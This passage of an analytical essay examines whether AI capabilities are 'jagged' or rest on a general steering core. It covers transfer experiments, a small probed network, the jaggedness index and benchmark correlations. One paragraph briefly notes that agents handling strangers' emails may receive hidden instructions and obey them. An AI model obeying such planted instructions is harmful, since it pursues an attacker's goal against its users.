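Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested one partial remedy, a harness that keeps a compact record of the player's plans, landmarks and recent actions. With an ordinary harness, Sol's Craftax score levelled off at about 11% however much the model reasoned. With the memory harness, the score kept rising with more reasoning, up to 15.8%. The smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models did better without the memory harness. The harness also gave advice about each floor, so somebody else had done part of the steering. Its record also covers only one game, which is much less than an employee learns in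 a year.

### A small network that learned what it needed

In large models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires, so they can't easily tell which ones a model has learned. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a small task in which he could check every step.

In each round, the network sees a board of four records. Each record puts a weight between 1/6 and 3/4 into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer depends only on the first slot's total. A total of 2 or more turns a hidden switch on, a total of 1 or less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it alone. The switch then sets the odds for the next board:

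| Switch | Next total is low | Next total is in between | Next total is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network has to predict these odds. Two games can end on the same board with the switch in different positions, so the network needs information from earlier boards as well as the current one.

Tsiokos trained recurrent networks of about 40,000 weights, which carry a memory from one round to the next, on the prediction alone. He trained each version three times from different random starting points, then used probes to find out what the networks had learned about the lower layer.

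After training, a probe could read the first slot's total correctly for 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which the prediction never uses, the probe's accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the task where the prediction could depend on any slot, all five totals became readable, at 88–95%. So the networks' grasp of the lower layer was patchy, and it followed what the upper layer required of them. (A drop in a probe's accuracy shows that the information became harder to read, and the network may still have it in some other form.)

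The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but Tsiokos also built games to catch mistakes, in which one low or high board came before up to eight in-between ones. In the worst of these, the predicted odds were wrong by about 0.25, which is the distance between the two rows of the table, so the network was predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position. A simple predictor that ignored earlier boards had a worst error of only 0.19. In a later version, Tsiokos checked every possible board and found that 433 of the networks' 473 misreadings were within 1/12 of a cutoff.

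He also gave networks the exact totals, and the form of the information mattered here too. Networks that received the totals with a separate input for each possible value misread at most two of the 24,435 boards. Those that received them as plain numbers misread between 10 and 317.

Networks didn't always use a step they had learned. Some learned to report the totals, mostly correctly, but didn't use those reports in their predictions. Connecting the two reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The networks also didn't reliably keep what they had learned. Tsiokos took a network that computed every total correctly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After a single update with the standard training method, it got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right in the three runs. Gentler updates did less damage.

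The networks only predicted and never chose an action, so the experiment doesn't test steering. It shows how training for one aim can leave a network with uneven supporting abilities, which is consistent with both views. Tsiokos stresses that he studied one kind of task in very small networks, and that nobody knows yet whether the result holds in larger systems.

### How much of a gain should carry over?

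Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited amount of effort that developers spread unevenly over many abilities. In this primarily theoretical paper, they prove, under several assumptions, that concentrating effort produces uneven gains, and that putting more into one ability leaves less for the others unless the abilities are coupled.

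Coupling means that the changes to a model's weights that improve one ability also improve another. For small changes, and two abilities that respond equally strongly to training,

gain in the second ability ≈ κ × gain in the first.

κ is 1 if the same changes improve both abilities, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and negative if improving one harms the other. If κ is 0.8, training that adds 10 points in programming adds about 8 in the second domain. The single-core view implies a clearly positive κ between any two domains that require steering. The separate-skills view implies that κ is near 0 except between similar domains, so the views disagree about a number that experiments can estimate.

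### Training on games, puzzles and mathematics

In one of the better-controlled experiments, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 100 games. They used the same recipe to train one copy on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems. Then they tested all the models on 3,100 problems from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems in areas such as algebra, logic and geometry.

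| Training | Accuracy on the reasoning problems |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games gave the largest gain, 7.44 points, which was 1.19 points more than training on mathematics (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02). The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of problems but not in training, so a second training run might have changed the order. The results were inconclusive on SWE-bench and on MathArena, a set of recent mathematics competitions.

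In other settings, training on games and puzzles has improved models' mathematics. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple arcade games improved a model's visual mathematics and reasoning by 12.3% overall, while training it to imitate examples of the same games lowered its results by 1.9%. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights improved on hard mathematics after training only on constraint-satisfaction puzzles. Adding a reward for unusual reasoning raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts by another 7 percentage points. The model saw no mathematics problems after pretraining, so the gain can't have come from extra mathematics practice.

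Other results are mixed. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08% but made it worse at programming. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on puzzles raised a model's score on a puzzle test to about 30%, while training on other domains barely helped. In the same study, a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 lower on science than one trained on science alone. The two studies used different puzzles, which may explain why only one found that training on mathematics helped with them.

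Transfer can also be lopsided. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model outside its training domain. Training improved this guarantee over the starting model's in nine of twelve domain pairs. Mathematics was the best domain to train on and raised the guarantee for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points. One shared skill would more naturally produce transfer in both directions, but transfer could still be lopsided if one domain exercises the skill less or is harder to improve in.

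Whether gains transfer also depends on the training method. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested whether models trained on one set of programming problems improved on others. With GRPO, a widely used method, the gains didn't carry over even to other programming tests. They did carry over with a method that learns only from programs that fail the checks. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that rewarding a model only for winning a card game can teach it game-specific rules like "King beats Queen". It reports strong transfer to mathematics and programming after adding rewards for reasoning that seemed useful beyond the game. A failure to transfer may therefore come from the training method, so it doesn't prove that the two domains share no skill.

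### Better steering or better habits?

A model can improve in an untrained domain without getting better at steering, for example by learning to write its answer in the expected form, reason for longer or check its arithmetic. In the REASONING GYM experiments, models improved quickly at the start, which the researchers attribute partly to learning the answer format. Karpathy's review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), describes models that learn from verifiable rewards to break problems into steps and to go back and forth until they work something out. Going back after a mistake is part of steering, but breaking a sum into smaller sums requires little or no steering and is useful in almost any problem.

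*Where and What to Reward?* suggests that habits account for much of the transfer. In its experiments, a model trained on chat prompts, with a reward model grading its answers, improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as a model trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. The chat training probably didn't teach the model new mathematics. More likely, both kinds of training helped the models use mathematics they had already learned in pretraining. The result also complicates Karpathy's explanation of the high points, because mathematics improved almost as much without any verifiable reward.

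The GlyphBench experiment supports the same conclusion. A game requires a player to act, see what happens and adjust, while most mathematics problems only require an answer. If practice at steering caused the gain, training on games should have helped much more than training on mathematics, but it helped by only 1.19 points more, about a sixth of the total gain from games. The reasoning problems also require a direct answer and present no obstacles, so they are a poor test of steering. SWE-bench requires more steering, and the change there was inconclusive.

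Habits don't fully explain why training in one domain helps in others. In *Play to Generalize*, models trained on Snake improved most clearly on questions about expressions and coordinates, while models trained to work out how an object had rotated improved on questions about angles and lengths. A general habit such as longer reasoning would have helped equally with all of these. The models seem instead to have learned several specific skills, each useful on similar problems, as the separate-skills view predicts.

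### Training agents and then moving them

A better test of steering trains a model in one environment and tests it in another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using five environments and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and moves around a simple grid in BabyAI. The researchers compared each trained model with the same model before training.

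These are the changes in score, in points, for the larger model:

| Trained on | Same environment | Average of the other four | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | No losses |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

The larger model gained about 41 points on average in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both models, scores rose in 28 of the 40 cases where the researchers tested a model outside its training environment.

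In the *s* × *k* model, training in one environment can improve both steering skill and the supports for that environment, such as knowing which commands a website accepts. Only the steering skill should carry over to other environments. The larger model scored 37.4 on average before training, so its gain of 3.4 in other environments is an improvement of about 9%. In the environment it trained on, its scores roughly doubled. If the whole gain in other environments came from better steering, steering skill rose by about 9%, and almost all the rest of the improvement was local to the training environment. This fits either the separate-skills view or a weak core that benefits only a little from practice.

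The models generalised well from easy to hard tasks within a single environment, but their generalisation between environments was limited. Training the larger model on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

When training in one domain helps in another, it is mostly because the two have a similar structure. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the biggest gain between any two environments. Both environments depend on searching. Xi and colleagues found that the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details.

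The failures are more informative about steering. In one case the researchers describe, an agent trained on household tasks kept sending nearly identical searches and getting the same replies, while the agent trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific until one worked. A general steering skill should carry this ability to adjust after a failure from one environment to another. This is a single case, but GPT-5-mini sorted a wider set of failures, and the results point the same way. In every setting, more than 10% of failures involved agents that were too confident in their first idea and didn't check it.

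Xi and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the large loss in WebShop after BabyAI training. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on the list. *Gym-V* (2026), which presents a set of visual environments, describes a similar problem, in which a model learns a default strategy that works in one environment and is wrong in another. It also reports that transfer was sparser and more fragile between games played over many turns than between single-answer tasks, although training on several different games improved results on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling in.

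Negotiation follows the same pattern. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six social environments. Training on haggling in one market raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the second raised its score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on scheduling appointments made it worse at haggling and at job interviews. Both markets involve agreeing on a price, while the calendar task may reward being accommodating, which is a bad way to haggle.

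A few results give more support to a general skill. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's results on other games, on planning problems and in WebShop. The 2026 paper that divides goal pursuit into four capabilities is named after a similar result, that training on office work improves software engineering. Office work and software engineering both involve long tasks, so this result is close to what the single-core view predicts, though they probably also share supports such as reading documents and using files.

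A model can learn a new skill without losing an old one. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, versus 80.9 for a model trained on TextCraft alone. A developer can therefore build a broad agent by adding one environment after another. Such an agent would look general even if it had learned each domain separately.

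### Do models generalise worse than people?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, only more so.

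Xi and colleagues' results mostly support him. Training on BabyAI, a grid game, made the larger model lose most of its score on WebShop, an online shopping task. We wouldn't expect an office worker who spent a month on a grid game to lose most of their ability to shop online.

The comparison with people is less clear for gains. Sala and Gobet concluded that people who train in chess or music rarely improve at very different skills, so people also transfer little between distant domains. But people are good at learning a new domain after a little practice. Most of the transfer experiments don't measure this ability, because they test a model in the new domain without letting it practise there. The closest comparison with people is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra, with memory, beat the human baseline on nearly every level of games it hadn't seen. This result came ten months after Sutskever's remark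 and counts against applying the remark to the newest models, at least for short games with fixed rules.

The transfer experiments can't show whether the leading models have changed, because the models with reported sizes have only 3 to 7 billion weights. Within that range, size made little difference. Xi and colleagues' larger model has more than twice as many weights as their smaller one, but its average gain in untrained environments was almost the same.

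## How is the unevenness measured, and will it shrink as models improve?

Only the companies that make the leading models can retrain them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the transfer experiments on the strongest systems, but they can compare each release with the one before it. If the gaps in a profile close over time, it matters which ones close together and what closed them. To track this, researchers need a way to measure how uneven a profile is.

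### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a measure in January 2026. They start by putting each score on a human scale,

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ.

Here *x* is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average, and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much they vary. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model with a *z* of 1 beats about 84% of people. Morris and colleagues then replace any *z* above 3 with 3 and any *z* below −3 with −3, so that one extreme score can't have too much influence on the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting scores across all the tasks. It is 0 for a model that is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same margin on every task.

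| Model | Mathematics (human average 6.24, σ 3.5) | Visual puzzles (human average 64.2%, σ 22.8) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so *z* = 1.99 | 41%, so *z* = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so *z* = 2.29 | 75%, so *z* = 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro gets (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The index fell because *z* rose by 1.49 on the puzzles and by only 0.30 in mathematics.

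The example shows only that Gemini became more even across two tests. Morris and colleagues used it to illustrate the method and left the measurement of full profiles to later research. The index also depends heavily on the list of tasks. Suppose a model has a *z* of 2 on tasks like mathematics and −1 on tasks like the puzzles. If the list has equal numbers of each, the index is 1.50, but if nine in ten are like mathematics, it is 0.90. Morris and colleagues suggest basing the list on the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish, on practical skills such as coding, or on what people use AI for.

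The human averages in the example also come from different groups, entrants to a selective contest for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. An ordinary adult would probably solve very few of the contest problems, so both models would reach the limit of 3 against that baseline. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the index can miss

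The limit of 3 can hide unevenness completely. Suppose a model's true *z* scores are 10 in mathematics and 3.1 on the puzzles. Both become 3, so the index is 0, the same as for a perfectly smooth model. Without the limit, the index would be 3.45. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a median-based alternative, which extreme scores affect less.

Unevenness would still matter for choosing between the single-core and separate-skills views if all of a model's abilities were superhuman, because the views differ on how those abilities are related. Unevenness above the human level may not matter for jobs. One Useful Thing describes an argument by the writer Tomas Pueyo that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so a model's relative weakness at running a vending machine won't matter once it runs one better than any person.

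The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score is a *z* of 2.50 on the mathematics test (15 out of 15) and 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro therefore had little room left to improve in mathematics but plenty on the puzzles, so its successors' index will tend to fall whatever causes their improvement. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47.

Another problem is that equal steps on a scale may not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to claims about how fast AI is progressing, but it also applies to measures of spread. Nobody knows whether going from 41% to 75% on the puzzles required a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 13.20 to 14.25 in mathematics.

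*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures unevenness without comparing models to people. It generates a large set of strategy games, places each game on five scales, and uses the scales to predict how well a model will do at it. Its "local jaggedness" is how far the model's actual results differ from those predictions, after allowing for random error. This measure is high when a model plays one game well and a very similar one badly.

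This measure is closer to the question about steering, because similar games need similar supporting abilities. If steering skill is general, a model should do about equally well at two similar games. But the measurements are still rough. When the researchers split each game's data in half and ranked nine models with each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.57. Llama 3.3 70B ranked first in both halves, at 0.34 and 0.36, and Qwen 3.5 was a distant second, at 0.18 and 0.16.

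### Do scores on different tests rise and fall together?

The jaggedness index describes one model. Other researchers compare many models to see how closely their scores on different tests move together, mainly using the first principal component. Suppose ten models take a mathematics test and a coding test. A researcher rescales the scores so that both tests have the same spread, then plots each model as a point, with mathematics on one axis and coding on the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. Its share of the variance is the fraction of the differences between models that a single number per model can capture.

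If the two tests have a positive correlation *r*, the share is (1 + *r*) / 2. It is 100% when one score fixes the other exactly, and 50% when they are unrelated. For *K* tests that all have the same correlation with each other, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

Four unrelated tests therefore give 25%, and four tests with correlations of 0.9 give 92.5%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. G is his AI counterpart of psychologists' *g*. Few models had scores on all the same tests, so his main results use four that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs. A second set of tests adds GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

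| Tests | Models | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| Four | April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| Four | After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |
| Five | March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Five | April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| Five | All periods | 19 | 90% |
| Five | All periods, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |

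Among models released around the same time, the share fell from 92% to 77% on five tests and from 92% to 64% on four. Krakauer's abstract gives the first fall as 90% to 77%, but the 90% covers models from every period. Later models are better at everything, which raises their scores together, so the share for all 19 models also drops from 90% to 77% when he subtracts the average improvement with release date.

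Krakauer thinks the shared component peaked when every developer followed the same recipe of larger networks and more text, so models differed mainly in scale. Later, developers specialised in different areas, such as long reasoning or coding.

There is too little data to show a decline, since the 64% comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any relationship between the four tests. The first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and chance would produce this more often with four models. The average correlation between tests in the middle period was 0.73. For a single pair of tests and seven models, a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones in, the first component's share on four tests stayed above 90%.

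Ceiling effects may also explain some of the fall in correlations. When most new models get nearly everything right on an arithmetic test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which is unrelated to the noise on other tests. Correlations then fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer points out that a test near its ceiling is useless for this kind of analysis.

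He also argues that specialised skills lie beneath the shared component. After removing it, he found that seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that models trade one ability off against another. But removing the component would produce nearly this average by itself. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that do this have an average correlation of about −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and arithmetic with short programs (0.53), which suggests two groups of skills.

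### A second component for long computer tasks

None of Krakauer's five tests requires much steering. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers a wider set, including tests in which a model operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. A second component, only borderline significant, was high for models that did well on these long tasks but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and GPT-5 ranked lowest.

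Defenders of the single-core view could argue that this second component is steering skill, which varies separately from knowledge. But two of the tests with the largest weights involve operating a computer by sight, so models that do well on them may share a supporting ability. Epoch AI offers a third explanation, that Anthropic deliberately focused on coding agents and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics.

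Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

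Other comparisons of tests have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation between models' rankings of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A general ability would explain why the second figure is almost as high as the first, but so would a wide range of release dates, since models released years apart rank in the same order on nearly any test.

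*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on GPQA and SWE-bench for 34 models from ten developers. The overall correlation was 0.72, but the slope of the line linking the two scores ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek's models to 1.15 for Google's. If one ability drove both scores, we'd expect more similar slopes. However, the preprint covers only two benchmarks, and with 34 models spread across ten developers, some slopes must rest on very few points.

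Researchers don't agree on the number of components either. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that we can measure how broadly capable a model is without settling this. An engineer can build a robot that does well on average at handball, badminton and polo without assuming that it has an "athletic intelligence". Such an average works for choosing a product, but a developer or regulator can't use it to predict whether the robot would also be good at tennis.

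### How the index and the shared component can both fall

Gemini's jaggedness index fell between two releases, which sounds like convergence, while Krakauer's shared component fell over an earlier period, which sounds like the opposite. The two results are compatible, because the index compares the scores of one model with each other, and the shared component compares models. Here is an invented example with two tests:

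| Generation | Each model's *z* in mathematics and puzzles | Each model's index | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | (0, −3), (1, −2), (2, −1) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 100% |
| Newer | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 50% |

The older models are all lopsided in the same way, and a model that scores higher than another on the mathematics test also scores higher on the puzzle test by the same amount. The newer models are nearly even, but a model's mathematics score no longer helps predict its puzzle score. A drop in the unevenness index therefore doesn't show that a single ability underlies the scores, and models can have a large shared component while still being uneven.

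### Newer data, with people on the same scale

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers models released up to the summer of 2026 and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people get abstract puzzles right and graduate-level science questions wrong, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale fits both groups. The index therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability.

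On three of the four abilities, the best models stood in very different places:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, they had passed every group of people.
- On long tasks that require a model to act, they were reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the researchers' extrapolation has them passing committees of experts by mid-2027.
- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults, and the extrapolation has them reaching domain experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers in mid-2028.

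(The fourth ability is old question-answering tests, which no leading model has taken recently.)

The models' lead in science is less impressive than it sounds. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%, but according to the paper, such tests reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. The profile is still jagged, and the other two results are forecasts that its gaps will close at different times.

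Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did, which counts against using a single number to describe all abilities. But only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks has data, and the calculation didn't settle on one answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed people differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average adults on the puzzles and about to pass every group of people on long tasks, though the dates are rough guesses.

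### Why the unevenness might last

Toner gives four reasons to expect the unevenness to persist. Two have already come up, namely that some tasks are hard to check automatically and some depend on context that nobody has written down. The third is that some settings have adversaries. Nobody is trying to mislead the AI a scientist uses to analyse data, but an agent that handles strangers' emails may receive hidden instructions, and a military system has opponents who want to fool it. Anthropic's shop had a mild version of this problem when the staff tried to trick Claudius.

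Toner's fourth reason is that much work is physical or depends on physical experience. Robots can already mix certain powders and liquids and measure their properties, so AI could soon speed up that kind of materials research. But her husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. A senior colleague with decades in the laboratory could advise him by video call, so giving that advice would count as a "cognitive" task by the usual definition. Toner doubts that an AI system without that experience would do it well.

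Of the four reasons, missing context and missing means to act are mostly failures of support that would also hamper people. Dealing with an adversary who reacts, as in chess, is the purest form of steering, so a strong general steerer should cope with it. However, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may be competently pursuing the wrong target.

There is little direct evidence that hard-to-check tasks lag behind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures has clearly sped up since 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The measures come largely from programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether this is true.

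Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theoretical reason why more training might not reduce the unevenness. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with planks that sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is over the long gaps, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the average underfoot to 3.4, but 80% of the walk is still over the long gaps. Gans argues that this is why scores improve while surprising failures continue.

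This conclusion assumes that the builders add new pylons at the same rate everywhere. If they put them all in the 8-metre gaps instead, they could divide each of those gaps into three of about 2.7 metres. With the same number of pylons, the average gap underfoot would be about 2.5 metres, and the bridge would be far more even.

Developers target models' weaknesses. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. He gives the example of mathematics, where models improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. In his account, developers fix such problems in sudden jumps, and other weaknesses remain visible after each one.

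He also argues that small weaknesses can matter a lot. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would have taken people about 12 years of work. It screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limits accounted for fewer than 1% of the errors, but someone still had to handle those cases. Since GPT-4.1 lacked only access to files and email, the example is little evidence of whether it could steer.

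### Why it might shrink

The simplest argument that the unevenness will shrink is that developers can train on almost everything. Epoch AI doubts that this has any limit in principle, and quotes the commentator Steve Newman asking how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. Clock reading shows how this might work. *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (Exame, 2026) reports that photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, so models may memorise patterns instead of learning the rule. A developer could fix this by training on millions of clock images generated by a program, which would cover every time and label each image with the correct answer.

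Models have recently narrowed other gaps quickly. TinyFish (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best score on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, compared with 72% for people.

Better memory could close several gaps at once. Mollick lists the inability to learn permanently from new tasks as a major source of jaggedness, and in late 2025 he described memory as the weak spot that was improving least. Since then, memory features in the harness have brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. These features carry information only within one game, so they are a partial substitute for learning on the job. If developers found a way for models to learn continually, models could in theory pick up each company's unwritten rules as a new employee does, which would remove much of Toner's second source.

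The strongest claim, which Toner describes, is that once AI can automate AI research, it will get good at whatever it is bad at. Morris and colleagues expect models to stay jagged, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning to remove its relative weaknesses. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but warned that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

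Faster progress isn't necessarily more even. To repair a weakness, a system has to notice it and tell whether the repair worked. This is easy for reading clocks and hard for business strategy, so automated research would still face Toner's first source of unevenness. It might speed up progress on skills developers can already measure and make the profile more jagged for a while. A system that taught itself business strategy despite this would be strong evidence of a general steering skill by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, which is how much a system can learn.

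Toner argues that the order in which AI abilities arrive will matter, because the gaps between them could last for years. But she thinks AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and that it will be disruptive well before then.

### What would closing gaps show about a steering core?

A falling index can't decide between the two views, because what matters is why the gaps closed. Four cases are possible:

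| What happens to the gaps | What developers did | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| They close one at a time | Trained for each domain | Separate skills |
| Several close at once | Repaired one support, such as memory | A strong core with weak supports |
| They close together | Improved the model without training for those domains | A core that is getting stronger |
| They close together | Trained for all the domains at once | Neither, because both views predict it |

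Outsiders can't tell the last two rows apart by looking at scores, which is the problem Epoch AI describes with the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI suggests testing something unusual that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component, but only the developers know what was in the training data.

A developer could run the test itself. Suppose a model is weak at ten tasks. Before the next release, the developer picks five of them at random, records which, and trains the model on those. If scores rise by 30 points on the trained tasks and 25 on the other five, a shared core is the best explanation. If scores on the other five rise by only 3, the skills look mostly separate. The choice has to be random because the developer would otherwise probably pick the tasks that are easiest to improve.

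Most recent gains fit the first or last row. OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary computer use, and developers have been paying for environments where models can practice it. Gemini improved on a visual-puzzle benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation believes developers' training had covered. Horizons on long tasks have grown at similar rates in different domains, but the gaps between domains have not closed. If two horizons both double every 89 days and one is a hundred times longer, the shorter one stays about 19 months behind.

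Mollick's lurches fit the second row better. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, AI tools could suddenly make much better slides and other visual documents, although the underlying models had been able to plan the content for over a year. ARC-AGI-3 gives a similar result for memory. In both cases, fixing one weakness revealed abilities the model already had, as the single-core view predicts for a strong core. But slides need very little steering, so the ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence.

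The third row has the least evidence behind it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026) describes how Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions. The model studied two apps for the keyboard to learn how its lights and knob worked, then produced six playable games at the first attempt. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties.

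The keyboard is unusual enough that Anthropic probably didn't train for it, but the work is still programming, which is where models get the most practice. The business is further from programming, and the model found a sensible way to use its strengths in reading and writing. Attracting paying readers for the newsletter takes months of steering, and Mollick had only just started, so it wasn't yet clear whether anyone would pay. He calls the model "almost" a general intelligence and still jagged, though he finds the unevenness harder to describe now that it no longer consists of simple errors.

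Some gaps also reopen. Mowshowitz wrote that working out what the user wanted had seemed to be a solved problem, but that with GPT-6.2 Astra the days when models struggled with it seemed to be back. If models had become better at understanding requests as a by-product of greater general ability, we wouldn't expect a model that is better at extremely hard problems to be worse at it. If his impression is right, understanding requests looks more like a skill that developers have to train for in each new model.

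*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that when a test finds agents can't do something, researchers repeat it on each new model, because abilities missing from one generation have often appeared in the next. It would also help to record what the developer changed each time, since a gap that closed after a new memory system is different evidence about whether steering skill is general than one that closed after a million practice runs.
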